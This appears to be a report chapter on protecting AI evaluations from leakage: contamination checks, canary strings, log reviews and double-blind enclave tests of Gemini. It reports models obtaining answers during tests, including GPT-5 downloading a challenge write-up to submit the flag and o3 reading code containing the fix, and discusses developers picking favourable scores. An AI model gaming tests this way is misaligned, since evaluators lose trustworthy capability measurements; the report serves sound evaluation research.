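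### Publishing part of a test

By mid-2026, Epoch AI had published 12 FrontierMath problems and kept the rest private. A public sample lets outsiders judge the format and difficulty. It also gives developers examples to imitate when they write practice questions, although 12 examples are of limited help.

The private part turned out to contain many mistakes, although expert mathematicians had written and vetted all the problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human experts checked the flags, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, a total of 42%, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

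Similar errors in a dangerous capability evaluation could hide a threat. If a third of the answer key were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score only 67%, and a company might conclude the model was safely below a 70% threshold.

A careful outside check of even a small random sample should have revealed the mistakes sooner. If 12 problems had been drawn at random from a set with this error rate, about five would have been faulty, and the chance that all 12 were sound would have been roughly one in 700. But evaluators tend to publish their clearest questions, so the public problems are not a random sample. Checking one can also take a mathematician hours or days. Publication lets outsiders check the problems but doesn't ensure that they do. One of the public problems contained a mistake that Epoch AI corrected only in January 2026, almost a year after it had finalized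 the public set. Several models had been giving the right answer to the question as printed.

The AI-assisted review suggests another way to check a private test, since a model can read every question without adding many human readers. If the material is hazardous, however, the model may refuse to review it, and if the model runs on a developer's servers, the developer may receive a copy of the test.

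### Full release

A fully public test gets the most scrutiny, but nothing protects it from training contamination once developers collect new data. That risk is acceptable for a defensive test such as CyberSOCEval, whose answers would be of little use to an attacker. But if the questions carry an information hazard, nobody can reverse their release, and a later correction to the marking key would make the hazardous answers more reliable.

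A newer set of open problems in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* series avoids part of this difficulty. The problems are public but unsolved, so a model has no answer to memorise. A program called a verifier checks each proposed solution. Epoch AI charges for access to the verifiers and has promised everyone the same terms, with no exclusive deals. That promise addresses the main complaint about its contract with OpenAI.

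Mathematicians welcome a solution to an open problem, but a correct answer to an unsolved question in a weapons test would be a new hazard created by the test.

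## Checking whether a model has already seen the material

Keeping a test secret protects its questions from now on, but a model may already have trained on the same material from another source. The most direct check is to search all of the model's training data, but developers rarely let outsiders do that. Most published checks therefore look for indirect signs in the model's answers, and each can detect only some kinds of leak.

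### Tracing sources and searching for copies

Before running a model, an evaluator can check whether any version of each document has already become public, for example as a conference poster, a thesis or a preprint. *BioStudyBench* (2026), a test based on new biomedical papers, dates each paper by its earliest appearance on a preprint server, on a journal's website or in print. This rule excluded 95 candidate papers that had earlier preprints.

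Tracing sources needs no access to the model, so it can't reveal a hazardous question to a developer. But it finds only the versions someone thinks to look for. A scientist who transcribes a protocol for TroubleshootingBench may not know that a former colleague has posted a similar one. Searching the web for distinctive phrases would help, but it would also send those phrases to the search company.

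Developers can search their own training data for test material. In *MiST*, Ovadia, Ben Zaken and colleagues (2026) describe doing this for a cybersecurity model. Security benchmarks often draw on the same public records that developers want to train on, so the team removed records by identifier, such as the catalogue numbers of flaws that appear in a benchmark's questions. They then filtered the training text for runs of 13 words that also occur in the benchmarks' questions, answers or instructions.

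Such a filter catches copies but misses paraphrases. A clock manual might explain that the clock stops every day at noon because the hammer catches on the frame of the bell. A forum post might say that at midday the hammer fouls the bell frame and everything halts. The two share no run of 13 words, yet either one reveals the answer. MiST's training data included deliberate paraphrases of public security records, because varied wording helps a model learn the content. The team kept the benchmark records out by removing them before generating the paraphrases. This method depends on the flaws having catalogue numbers, which laboratory protocols lack.

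The filter also covered only the data that Ovadia and colleagues added. MiST started from Qwen models that Alibaba had already trained, so the filter could not remove what those models had already learned. Comparing MiST with the original Qwen models partly solves this, since an earlier leak would help both.

Overlap searches can raise false alarms too. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of SQuAD, a reading test built on Wikipedia passages. Any training data that includes Wikipedia will match it, even if the data doesn't include the questions. Overlap searches are also hard to run for a secret test, because somebody has to hold both the questions and the training data to compare them.

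### Comparing items from before and after the cutoff

A model that does well on old items because it has seen them should do worse on items published after its training cutoff. *JavaVulBench* (2026), a test on flaws in Java code, labels flaws published before a model's cutoff "risky" for that model and later ones "clean". Users are expected to report both the overall score and the clean score. Models with different cutoffs get different clean items, so their clean scores are hard to compare.

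To avoid testing models on material they have already seen, *BioStudyBench* uses only papers that first appeared after June 2026, the latest cutoff among its eight models. Telling a model to ignore what it learned after a certain date is no substitute, because in research that *BioStudyBench* cites, models told to do this still used later knowledge when it was relevant and recalled memorised values.

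A model may do worse on newer items only because they are harder. *Can Large Language Models Reason About Complex Execution Paths?* (2025) tested OpenAI's o3-mini on programs from before and after its training cutoff of October 2023, and the model did worse on the later ones. But the later programs also had longer paths, averaging 289 statements compared with 220. Three models that could have trained on all the programs also did worse on the later ones.

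Models with later training cutoffs can serve as a control for differences in difficulty. Suppose one model's cutoff falls halfway through the period a test covers, and its score drops from 70% on older items to 55% on newer ones. A second model, trained after all the items came out, drops from 72% to 62%. The second model's 10-point drop suggests that the newer items are harder. The remaining five points or so of the first model's drop could be due to its having seen the older items in training.

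*Chasing Shadows* (2025), a study of common mistakes in security research with language models, recommends using only items from after the model's training cutoff where possible, and otherwise comparing performance on items from before and after it. It adds that a significant drop after the cutoff may indicate the absence of leakage. This looks like a slip, because leakage would produce such a drop.

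*PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) applied a cutoff comparison to hacking skill. The test divides an attack on a web system into stages, with 346 tasks across 12 simulated systems. The systems contain 208 catalogued flaws and 83 other weaknesses, such as poor passwords and configuration mistakes. For each of nine models, the researchers separated the flaws catalogued before its cutoff from everything else. The last two columns below give the score on the older group minus the score on the rest, on a scale from 0 to 1.

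| Model | Cutoff | Catalogued flaws newer than cutoff | Difference in listing weaknesses | Difference in working exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | September 2021 | 136 | +0.12 | −0.29 |
| GPT-4o mini | October 2023 | 53 | +0.30 | −0.30 |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 53 | +0.30 | −0.49 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | June 2024 | 29 | +0.12 | −0.43 |
| Qwen-Max | June 2024 | 29 | +0.20 | −0.71 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | July 2024 | 25 | +0.10 | −0.45 |
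| DeepSeek-R1 | July 2024 | 25 | +0.16 | −0.43 |
| Claude 3.7 | October 2024 | 13 | +0.28 | −0.75 |
| Qwen-Plus | March 2025 | 11 | +0.18 | −0.59 |

Yang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for older flaws across the stages and concluded that exposure had a limited effect. But all nine models did better on older flaws in the stage where they listed weaknesses, and worse in the stage where they wrote working exploits. Exposure could explain the better results at listing weaknesses but not the worse results at writing exploits.

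The make-up of the groups may explain both. For Qwen-Plus, 83 of the 94 entries in the second group are weaknesses without a catalogue number, not newer flaws. Models listed weaknesses using web searches, which find catalogued flaws easily, while uncatalogued weaknesses are scattered across blog posts and forum threads. Once found, an uncatalogued weakness such as a poor password is probably easier to exploit than a software flaw. The comparison may therefore reflect the difference between catalogued and uncatalogued weaknesses more than the difference between old and new ones. Leaving out the uncatalogued weaknesses would fix that, but leave Qwen-Plus with only 11 newer flaws.

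The systems also included one flaw with no public record, and none of the models identified it. That is the expected result if the models depended on public information, but a single flaw is weak evidence.

### Asking a model to complete hidden text

A model that has memorised a test can sometimes recite it. To check for this, the evaluator hides part of a question, such as one of the answer options, and asks the model for the exact missing words. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which GPT-4 and Claude filled such gaps far more accurately than guessing could explain.

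OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) documents the clearest recent case of training contamination. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bugs from public software projects. The model receives a description of the bug and the code as it was before the fix, and it passes if its own fix satisfies hidden automated tests.

OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the checks required a parameter whose name the description didn't give. The model's written reasoning mentioned that parameter and roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

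The company then had GPT-5 question three models about every task. GPT-5 knew the description, the original repair and the checks, and had 15 turns to get the other model to reveal details it had not been given. A judge model rated each reply, and a second judge made sure that GPT-5 had not given away the answer in strong cases. People reviewed the strong examples that OpenAI published:

- GPT-5.2 received a fragment of a description about a missing username. It reproduced the repair, including a test for a missing password that the fragment did not mention.
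- Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and method that a repair had changed. It quoted the four lines of code involved and the programmer's comment above them, word for word.
- Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's identification number. It gave details of the description and the repair, with the correct line numbers.

These examples prove that each model had seen some of the material. They do not show how much this raised its score, and OpenAI does not report how many of the 500 tasks gave strong evidence of prior exposure. The models may have learned the repairs from the projects' public code without ever seeing the benchmark itself, in which case keeping the benchmark private would not have helped.

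Contamination especially helped the models because many of the checks were faulty. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its o3 model often failed and found serious problems in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. Some checks required a function name that the description never gave, so a skilled programmer would fail them, but a model that had memorized the original repair could pass. If nobody could pass the 82 tasks without prior knowledge, an uncontaminated model could score at most about 84%. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI concluded that such gains increasingly reflected prior exposure to the tasks, and it stopped reporting scores on the test.

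OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where the same method found fewer and milder cases of contamination and no model reproduced a complete repair. In a later audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken, so the benchmark could still measure ability poorly despite having less contamination.

Failure to recite a text is weak evidence that a model never saw it. *Chasing Shadows* reports reconstruction experiments on PrimeVul, a collection of flawed code from well-known public projects. The experiments showed no sign that the models had trained on those projects. The researchers found this surprising and did not rule out a leak. A model can learn from a text without being able to repeat it, and the result of such a test depends heavily on how hard the evaluator tries. GPT-5, for example, had the answers and 15 turns to adapt its questions.

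Running this check on a secret test reveals part of the test, through the prompt, to whoever hosts the model. If the questions are hazardous, the model may also refuse to continue the text, and the evaluator could mistake the refusal for a sign that the model has not seen it.

### Looking for canary strings

A canary string is a unique marker, such as 32 random hexadecimal digits, that a test's creator puts in every file. Developers can then leave any file containing the string out of their training data. Anyone can also test a model by giving it the first half of the string and asking for the rest. The chance of guessing the other 16 digits is 1 in 16¹⁶, or about 1 in 18 billion billion, so a correct answer means the model has almost certainly seen the string.

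A model that reproduces a test's canary string may not have seen the questions, because a web page that discusses the test could quote the string. Failing to reproduce it doesn't rule out exposure either, since someone may have copied the questions without the string, or the model may have seen the string too rarely to memorise it. Canary strings also don't protect against paraphrased questions. OpenAI advises developers to filter strictly by canary strings and benchmark creators to protect their files with passwords.

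If an evaluator puts a secret string in unpublished material, the string can help show whether a model has seen that material, but developers can't use it to filter the material out of training data because they don't know it. The string also marks only the evaluator's own files, so if a laboratory publishes the protocol behind a question, the published version won't contain it.

### Comparing an old set with a fresh twin

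Another approach is to write a second set of questions as similar as possible to the first and see whether the model does worse on it. The best-known example is GSM1k, introduced in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) as a counterpart to GSM8k, a widely used set of school arithmetic problems. Some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new problems, and several model families did worse on them at almost every size. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop.

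The researchers also measured how likely each model was to generate the old problems word for word. Models that were more likely to do so tended to have a larger gap between the two sets, which suggests that contamination is one of the causes. Even the models with the largest gaps could solve many of the new problems, so they had not relied on memory alone.

A twin can reveal an inflated score without access to the training data or the model's internal probabilities. But it needs to be as difficult as the original, which is easier to arrange for school arithmetic than for virology. It also takes a lot of material. A second TroubleshootingBench would require another 52 protocols. Even then, with 156 questions in each set, the margin of error on the difference between their scores would be about 11 points, so an inflation of 8 points could go unnoticed.

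Paraphrasing the old questions, as Xiao and Cheng did, takes much less work, but a paraphrase keeps the same answer. A model that has learned the answer may recognise it in new words and score as well on the paraphrases as on the originals. Neither method detects tuning towards a format well, because the new questions usually share the format of the old ones.

### Testing for a preference for the published order

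The order of questions in a test usually has no meaning. A model that has never seen the test has no reason to find the published order more likely than any other, but a model that memorised the file does. Oren and colleagues turned this into a statistical test. The evaluator joins all the questions into one long text, obtains the probability that the model assigns to it, and repeats this with the questions shuffled. The p-value is:

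p = (k + 1) ÷ (m + 1)

Here m is the number of shuffles, and k is the number to which the model assigns a higher probability than to the published order. If the published order is more probable than all 999 shuffles, k is 0 and p is 1 ÷ 1,000. A model that had never seen the test would produce this result only once in a thousand times. If 49 of the shuffles were more probable, p would be 50 ÷ 1,000, or 5%, which is weak evidence.

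The p-value is not the probability that the model has not seen the questions. With m shuffles, it also can't fall below 1 ÷ (m + 1), so very strong evidence requires a huge number of shuffles. Oren and colleagues therefore developed a second version without this minimum. It splits the questions into groups, such as 50 groups of 20, compares the published order with the average shuffled order within each group, and then combines the results.

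To test what the method could detect, the researchers trained a small model on Wikipedia text mixed with ten known test sets. The method missed all three sets that appeared once in the training data, with p-values from 0.16 to 0.48. For the sets that appeared ten or more times, the p-values were below one in a billion. Detection became reliable at around four copies. The method could therefore miss a single copy, although the researchers cite earlier work in which one copy barely affected scores.

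They then tested five public models on up to eight benchmarks and found little evidence of contamination. The lowest of the 38 p-values was 0.001, for Mistral-7B on a set of science questions. If all the models were clean, the chance of at least one p-value that low in 38 independent tests would be about 4%, so they treated this result as borderline.

*MEGAVERSE* (2023) used the same approach on multilingual tests, with a threshold of 0.001, and reported contamination in every open model it checked except one. Those models may well have seen the tests, but the method assumes that the published order is arbitrary. If a file keeps related questions together, any model can assign it a higher probability than a shuffled version, even if it has never seen the file. Oren and colleagues suspected this problem in at least 14 of the 57 subject files in MMLU, a general-knowledge test.

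A related method shuffles the answer options within each question. *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation* (2025) found it effective but slow, and prone to flagging questions whose options usually come in a standard order. A question with four options has only 24 possible orders, but one with ten, the most in the Virology Capabilities Test, has 3.6 million. Like the original order test, the shuffling method needs probabilities that closed models don't supply. A faster method worked on closed models but was bad at finding leaked questions.

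The same paper shows that flagged questions don't necessarily inflate a model's score. When the researchers removed MMLU questions that met the looser of their two definitions of leakage, every model's accuracy went up, because the models had done worse on those questions than on the others.

The order test is of little use for a set that never had a public order, because the model had no published file to memorise. An evaluator could use the order in its own private file, and a low p-value would suggest that this file had leaked. But a high p-value would not show that the questions or their sources had stayed out of training, because someone might have leaked the questions one at a time or published the protocols behind them. Oren and colleagues acknowledge that their method covers only word-for-word copies of the test, not the sources used to write it. For TroubleshootingBench, a p-value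 of 0.4 would be unsurprising even if a model had been trained on all 52 protocols.

### Finding answers looked up during the test

None of these methods detects solution contamination, which happens after training. Evaluators have to look for it in the records of each run. CAISI did this in late 2025 with a tool that uses a language model to search the logs, and its staff confirmed each reported success by hand. They found that GPT-5 had looked up three answers on Cybench's 40 tasks and o3 had looked up one. In one run, GPT-5 downloaded a write-up of the challenge, searched it for text in the format of the answer and submitted the match.

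Three answers would have added 7.5 percentage points to GPT-5's score if it had attempted each task once and would otherwise have failed those three. The true effect is unclear because CAISI gave models different numbers of attempts, and GPT-5 might have solved some of those tasks anyway. Only two models succeeded in this way, and both were among the newer and more capable ones, so the problem may grow as models get better at using the web.

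On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI had left internet access open so that models could install software. In two of 498 tasks, o3 used it to read a newer version of the code that already contained the fix. Failed attempts to take shortcuts were more common. On Cybench, every model tried at least once to guess an answer from the wording of the challenge, and none succeeded.

CAISI warns that its tool may have missed some cases. A log review also misses nearly all training contamination, because a model can give a memorized answer without searching for it. The exception is when the model's reasoning mentions remembering the answer, as GPT-5.2's did.

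OpenAI uses a blocklist for ProtocolQA and has people review the browsing records that a classifier flags, but both precautions leave gaps. A model can still find a copy on an unlisted site. Human reviewers remove false alarms, but they don't see the cheating that the classifier misses, so those answers still count towards the score.

Cutting off the web would close these gaps, though stray files and break-outs like the Hugging Face attack would remain a risk.

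### Whether private means clean

*Beyond Leaderboards* (Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues, 2026) uses private test data to compare models for business software and withholds the expected answers from the models, but states that private data alone do not guarantee that a test is uncontaminated. A private question may ask about something already published in different wording. A model trained on rewritten security records, as MiST was, could recognise a security flaw described in a private question even if no sentence in the question matched its training data.

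Part of the source material may also have appeared in an earlier publication. In the case of Google's AI co-scientist, a 2023 paper contained a key part of the "unpublished" answer. If *BioStudyBench* had relied on the journals' publication dates, it could have accepted papers whose preprints were already in the models' training data.

Akhtar and colleagues examined whether private tests at least stay useful for longer. They studied saturation in 60 benchmarks by comparing the best model's score with the fifth-best model's. Dividing the gap by its expected random error gives R, which they convert into an index:

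S = exp(−R²)

An index near 1 means the top models' scores are too close to tell the models apart. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high saturation (0.7 or more). The private benchmarks were about as saturated as the public ones, and the researchers advise against relying on secrecy alone.

However, only four of the 60 tests were private. If secrecy halved the risk of saturation, about one of those four would be saturated instead of two, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The study gives no good reason to believe that private tests last longer, but it can't rule that out.

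The figure of 29 also depends on how the researchers estimated random error. To stop very large tests from dominating, they used the square root of the number of questions, so MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, counts as having about 22. Its top five scores range from 98.2% to 99.2%, which gives an index of 0.92. Using all 500 problems would give 0.14, well below the threshold for high saturation. Akhtar and colleagues report that using full question counts hardly changed the benchmarks' ranking, but only 18% stayed in the same category.

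Saturation alone is not evidence of contamination. The leading models may all have learned the skill being tested, the test may have too few questions to separate them, or errors in the marking key may hold them all at the same level. LiveBench regularly adds new questions to prevent contamination, yet its saturation index was 0.99, with the best models scoring only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, because the models are level but well short of full marks. TroubleshootingBench, where the best general models have levelled off at about half marks, may be in a similar position. SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, was badly contaminated while its top scores were still rising.

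## Running the test without showing the developer the questions

The secret questions and the model must be on the same computer for the test to run. If the evaluator uses the developer's online interface (API), the questions arrive in readable form on the developer's computer. If the evaluator wants to use its own computer, the developer has to hand over the model's weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned. Weights cost tens of millions of dollars or more to produce, and a thief could use them without the developer's safeguards.

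*Position* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) calls this a mutual privacy problem, in which each side needs something that the other wants to keep private. The problem doesn't arise for open-weight models, which any evaluator can download. For closed models, the developer nearly always keeps the weights. Trask, Messing and colleagues write in *Double Blind Evals* (2026) that they know of no outside evaluator that has received a leading model's weights in readable form so that a test could stay private.

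Evaluators therefore send their questions to the developer or withhold the best ones. ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, has a "semi-private" part and a fully held-out part. Its makers tested OpenAI's o3 only on the semi-private part because, as Bucknall and colleagues explain, the test ran through OpenAI's API.

### Promises about what the developer keeps

Evaluators who send their questions to the developer can use a contract that forbids it to train on them or show them to certain staff. The contract may still let the developer store the questions, so the evaluator has to trust everyone with access to the stored copy and would have trouble proving a breach.

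A no-logging setting is meant to stop the developer's service from recording prompts and responses, but the evaluator has to trust that it covers every system the text passes through, including those that check for abuse or save data after a crash. Under zero data retention, the developer agrees to keep no copy of either once it has returned the response. Nobody outside the company can watch it delete the text, and the questions are still readable on its computers while the model is processing them.

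These promises may well have worked. Writing for Google DeepMind in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) say that no-logging and contracts "have long kept external test prompts confidential". Trask and colleagues, many of whom also work at Google, warn that private questions could still enter later training by accident under such arrangements. An evaluator cannot independently check whether this has happened.

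### How an enclave proves what it is running

An enclave is a hardware-protected computing environment whose contents even the machine's operator cannot read. Chip makers designed enclaves for customers who rent computers from a cloud company they don't fully trust. The chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory with a key that no software can read. It creates the key when the enclave starts and destroys it when the enclave stops.

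Encryption does not protect the questions if the program that receives them copies them to the developer, so the evaluator also has to know which program is running. The enclave proves this through attestation. As each layer of software loads, from the firmware up to the application, the system computes that layer's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character. The chip signs the hashes with a private key derived from secret numbers built into it at the factory. The chip maker publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

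Suppose the evaluator of the tower clocks is about to send fifty cases to an enclave. They first send a random number, which the signed report must include, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. They then compare the hashes in the report with those of the software they have decided to trust. If its source code is public and always compiles to the same file, they can build it and compute the hashes themselves. The report also contains an encryption key that the enclave made when it started. The evaluator uses this key to set up a connection so that only that enclave can read the cases.

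Attestation identifies the software, but the software could still have a security hole. On an ordinary operating system, for example, an administrator could log in remotely and change the program after the evaluator had checked it. Enclave software therefore disables remote logins and tightly limits outgoing messages.

### Two parties with secrets

Enclaves protect one customer from a cloud company, but an evaluation has two parties who need protection from each other. Trask and colleagues explain the solution with a classic puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their wealth. The millionaires agree on a short public program that takes both bank balances, outputs who is richer and deletes everything. Each checks that an enclave is running that program before sending in their own balance.

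In a double-blind evaluation, the weights and the questions replace the millionaires' balances as the private inputs. Both millionaires can read the whole program, but a developer's code for running its model contains trade secrets, and an evaluator's marking code may too. The proposed solution lets each side black out parts of its code. A tool called syft-restrict then checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. This is feasible because even secret code consists largely of ordinary operations, such as adding two arrays of numbers.

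OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, built the open-source program PySyft to manage the procedure, which has seven steps:

1. The developer gathers the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator gathers the questions and the evaluation code.
2. One side starts the enclave and pays for it. This side can also switch it off, but has no other privileges.
3. Each side asks the enclave for a signed hash of its software and checks it.
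4. If their code has to fit together closely, the sides exchange mock versions of the model and the questions to develop it on.
5. Each side uploads its real material and its code to the enclave.
6. Each side reads the other's code, apart from the hidden parts, and approves or rejects it.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the code and releases the result to one or both sides, as they agreed beforehand.

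The last step needs care because a model's answer often reveals the question, so the evaluator has to keep the answers from the developer too. For example, the answer "The hammer is catching on the bell frame" would tell the developer most of what a clock case was about.

### The 2024 trial

OpenMined first tried this procedure for a leading developer in 2024, with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute). Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that both sides used public stand-ins. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old open model from OpenAI, and the institute supplied five rows of CAMEL-bio, a set of biology questions and answers. The enclave ran in Microsoft's cloud on an NVIDIA H100, a processor for AI work.

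Preparing, approving and running the evaluation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the files, running the model and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, or about 4%, and people spent the rest reaching agreement.

The trial showed that a company and a government body could agree on a computation and have an enclave enforce the agreement. It did not test whether either would trust an enclave with a real secret. As Beers and Toner (2025) note in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, Anthropic could also read the institute's evaluation code. The evaluator could see the model's full design. This access would not matter for the GPT-2 model and public dataset used in the trial, but it could matter for a new model and a hazardous test.

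### The August 2026 pilot

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind and its partners announced the first double-blind evaluations to test a proprietary model on confidential questions. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, released a year earlier as the fastest and cheapest in its family.

Two organisations tested it separately. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes independent audits of AI companies, used prompts from AILuminate, a safety test run by the benchmarking group MLCommons. The prompts came from a reserve set that no model had processed, and covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and violent crime. The Singapore AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore's context.

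For the AVERI test, the enclave ran in Google's cloud on a machine with an Intel processor and one H100. The weights entered the enclave over an encrypted connection, and AVERI encrypted the prompts. Only AVERI could decrypt the model's responses, and its staff graded them. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see either evaluator's prompts or the responses.

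MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI gave Google a confidential account of its findings, which was mostly qualitative with some small-scale figures. An account detailed enough to help Google fix a weakness would probably also reveal something about the prompts that exposed it.

The partners published no score for Gemini, and their technical report doesn't give the number of prompts or the cost in money. Readers therefore cannot judge how precise the results were or what a second evaluator would have to pay. The report puts the computing overhead below 5%, but that figure comes from measurements NVIDIA published in 2023, not from the pilot. Studying a model's internal workings inside an enclave may add more overhead. Tinfoil (2026), which sells enclave computing, cites 33–38% for that kind of work.

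As in 2024, the human work was the larger burden. Trask and colleagues identify legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck. They hope checking an enclave will one day be as simple as looking for the padlock icon in a web browser.

An evaluator that hides its questions from a developer is not necessarily independent of that developer. AVERI took no payment for the work, but MINT Research notes that it accepts free use of models from several developers, including Google DeepMind.

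The pilot also differed from a dangerous capability evaluation because AILuminate measures whether a model's responses break a set of safety rules, so a model can do well by refusing. Capability evaluators often want a version without refusal training, and in a double-blind run the developer would be giving that version to people whose requests it could not monitor. A developer might trust a government laboratory with this access but could reasonably hesitate to offer it to every qualified evaluator.

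### How much the evaluators had to trust Google

Isaac and colleagues state that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The design supports this with three checks, but the technical report acknowledges that the pilot fell short on each of them:

| Check in the design | What happened in the pilot |
|---|---|
| The evaluator reads the developer's code, and hidden parts can use only approved functions | Google's model ran partly on proprietary code that AVERI could neither fully inspect nor restrict to an approved list |
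| Anyone can rebuild the enclave's software and get the same hashes | The operating system's source is open, but outsiders cannot reproduce the finished builds because these need private signing keys |
| Each side verifies the signed report for itself | Google's own services signed and verified the report |

Google judged that rebuilding the model's code entirely from open-source parts would take too much engineering for a pilot. AVERI knew this and accepted the arrangement.

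In the usual account of enclave security, the cloud company and the chip maker would have to collude to see a customer's data. Here Google owned the cloud and the model, supplied the uninspected code and verified the report. It might have been able to see the data without Intel's help if that code could send data out, or if its verification service had approved software it should have rejected. There is no sign that Google did anything like this, but the evaluators had to rely on trust more than the phrase "cannot see" suggests.

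The 2024 trial was stronger in this one respect because Microsoft and NVIDIA, which verified the enclave, were not parties to the evaluation. Google could get the same separation by using another company's cloud, though it might be unwilling to put its weights in a competitor's data centre. This would be less of an obstacle for a developer that already rents its computers.

The pilot still protected the questions against accidental leaks much better than an API would. Over an API, the questions enter the developer's ordinary systems, and one misconfigured log can keep them there. In the enclave, Google would probably have had to build a leak on purpose, in a system that another organisation had partly inspected.

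### Trust in the hardware

Even a perfect version of the design requires trust in the chip maker. The lowest layers of software are closed, so nobody outside Intel or AMD can rebuild them, and the design fails if a chip's secret numbers leak. The evaluator can at least refuse to use a chip whose security updates are out of date.

Researchers have broken enclaves. *Attestable Audits* (2025), which describes a prototype for running safety tests in Amazon's cloud, cites several kinds of attack. Some infer secrets from side effects such as timing, and others make the processor treat one piece of memory as two. The operator of a data centre has the physical access that some attacks require, so an enclave's security depends partly on who the operator is.

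Prompts may also leak from the systems around an enclave. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes a recent campaign by the security researcher HD Moore, who put fake secrets into prompts, sent them to AI providers and watched for anyone who used them. OpenRouter, a service that passes its customers' prompts to many providers, then disconnected three of the providers. One was apparently Phala, which runs models only in enclaves. This suggests that customers should not treat the word "enclave" as a guarantee of privacy, though it doesn't show that anyone broke an enclave.

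Large models pose a further difficulty because they need more than one processor. The pilot's model fitted on one H100, which has 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs 1,000 gigabytes for its weights alone, or at least 13 H100s. *Attestable Audits* noted in 2025 that protected computing did not yet work across several processors. Trask and colleagues say their next step is to make it do so. According to the account of the 2024 trial, larger clusters could also leak information about a model through the timing of messages between processors.

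Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs. These did not support enclaves as of October 2025, according to elsiejang1 in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*. A developer in that position also has to adapt its model to other hardware before it can hold a double-blind test.

### Which model was inside

An evaluator also needs to know that the tested model is the one the public will use. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a developer has an incentive to submit a safer version for testing and sell a more useful one.

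Attestation does not automatically prevent this. In the procedure above, the signed hashes cover the enclave's software but not the weights, which arrive later as data. A correct attestation report therefore shows that the expected program was running, but not which weights it ran. The enclave could also hash the weights and attach that hash to the results. Tinfoil lists confirmation of the correct weights among the benefits of enclaves. Beers and Toner described safeguards against switching models as a possible future addition to OpenMined's system. The report on the 2026 pilot does not describe any comparison with the version of Gemini that customers were using.

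A hash of the tested weights is useful only if it can be compared with another hash. To show that the public gets the same weights, the developer would have to serve them from enclaves that report the same hash. That may become practical. According to Miller, OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing private inference, which lets customers check what code handles their prompts. Even if the weights match, the tested and public versions could still differ in instructions, tools and computing budget.

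Trask and colleagues speculate that attestation could also make hacking tests safer, because an enclave would halt if the model tampered with its own weights or test environment. This would be valuable after the attack on Hugging Face in July. But the attestation they describe measures software as it loads, so catching later tampering would require repeated checks. A hacking test also needs tools and a target network, which add software for both sides to approve.

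### What hidden questions don't prevent

A developer can exploit a test without seeing any of it. Trask and colleagues recall that one company tested 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and published the best score. MINT Research identifies the company as Meta, which tested the versions before releasing Llama 4. An enclave would not have stopped this, because choosing the best version requires only the scores.

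On a dangerous capability evaluation, the developer might prefer the lowest score. Suppose it submits 27 versions of a model, each of which would answer 40% of all possible questions correctly. On a test of 156 questions, each score would have a standard error of about 3.9 points. If chance affected every version independently, the lowest of the 27 scores would be about 32%, two standard errors below the true rate. That is below the 36.4% threshold for TroubleshootingBench, although every version's true rate is above it. The actual effect would be smaller, because versions of the same model tend to miss the same questions. An evaluator can limit it further by allowing few runs and reporting how many took place.

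Running the test in the enclave also doesn't show whether the model was exposed to the questions, or the documents behind them, before the run. That requires the separate checks for earlier exposure, and leaks by other routes remain possible after the run. Keeping a question secret doesn't make it a good measure of danger, and it prevents the developer's scientists from pointing out errors.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

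Some researchers hope to replace part of the trust in hardware with mathematics. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a standard illustration, you want to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls have different colours. The friend hides the balls behind their back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. You say whether they swapped, and the two of you repeat the test. If the balls were identical, you could only guess, and you would have about a one in a million chance of being right 20 times in a row. Twenty correct answers therefore convince the friend that the balls differ, without revealing which ball is which colour.

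In an evaluation, the developer would first publish a cryptographic commitment to its model's weights, which fixes them without revealing them. It would then prove that those weights produced a given set of answers. This could rule out a switched model without requiring special chips, provided the developer also proved that its public service used the same weights.

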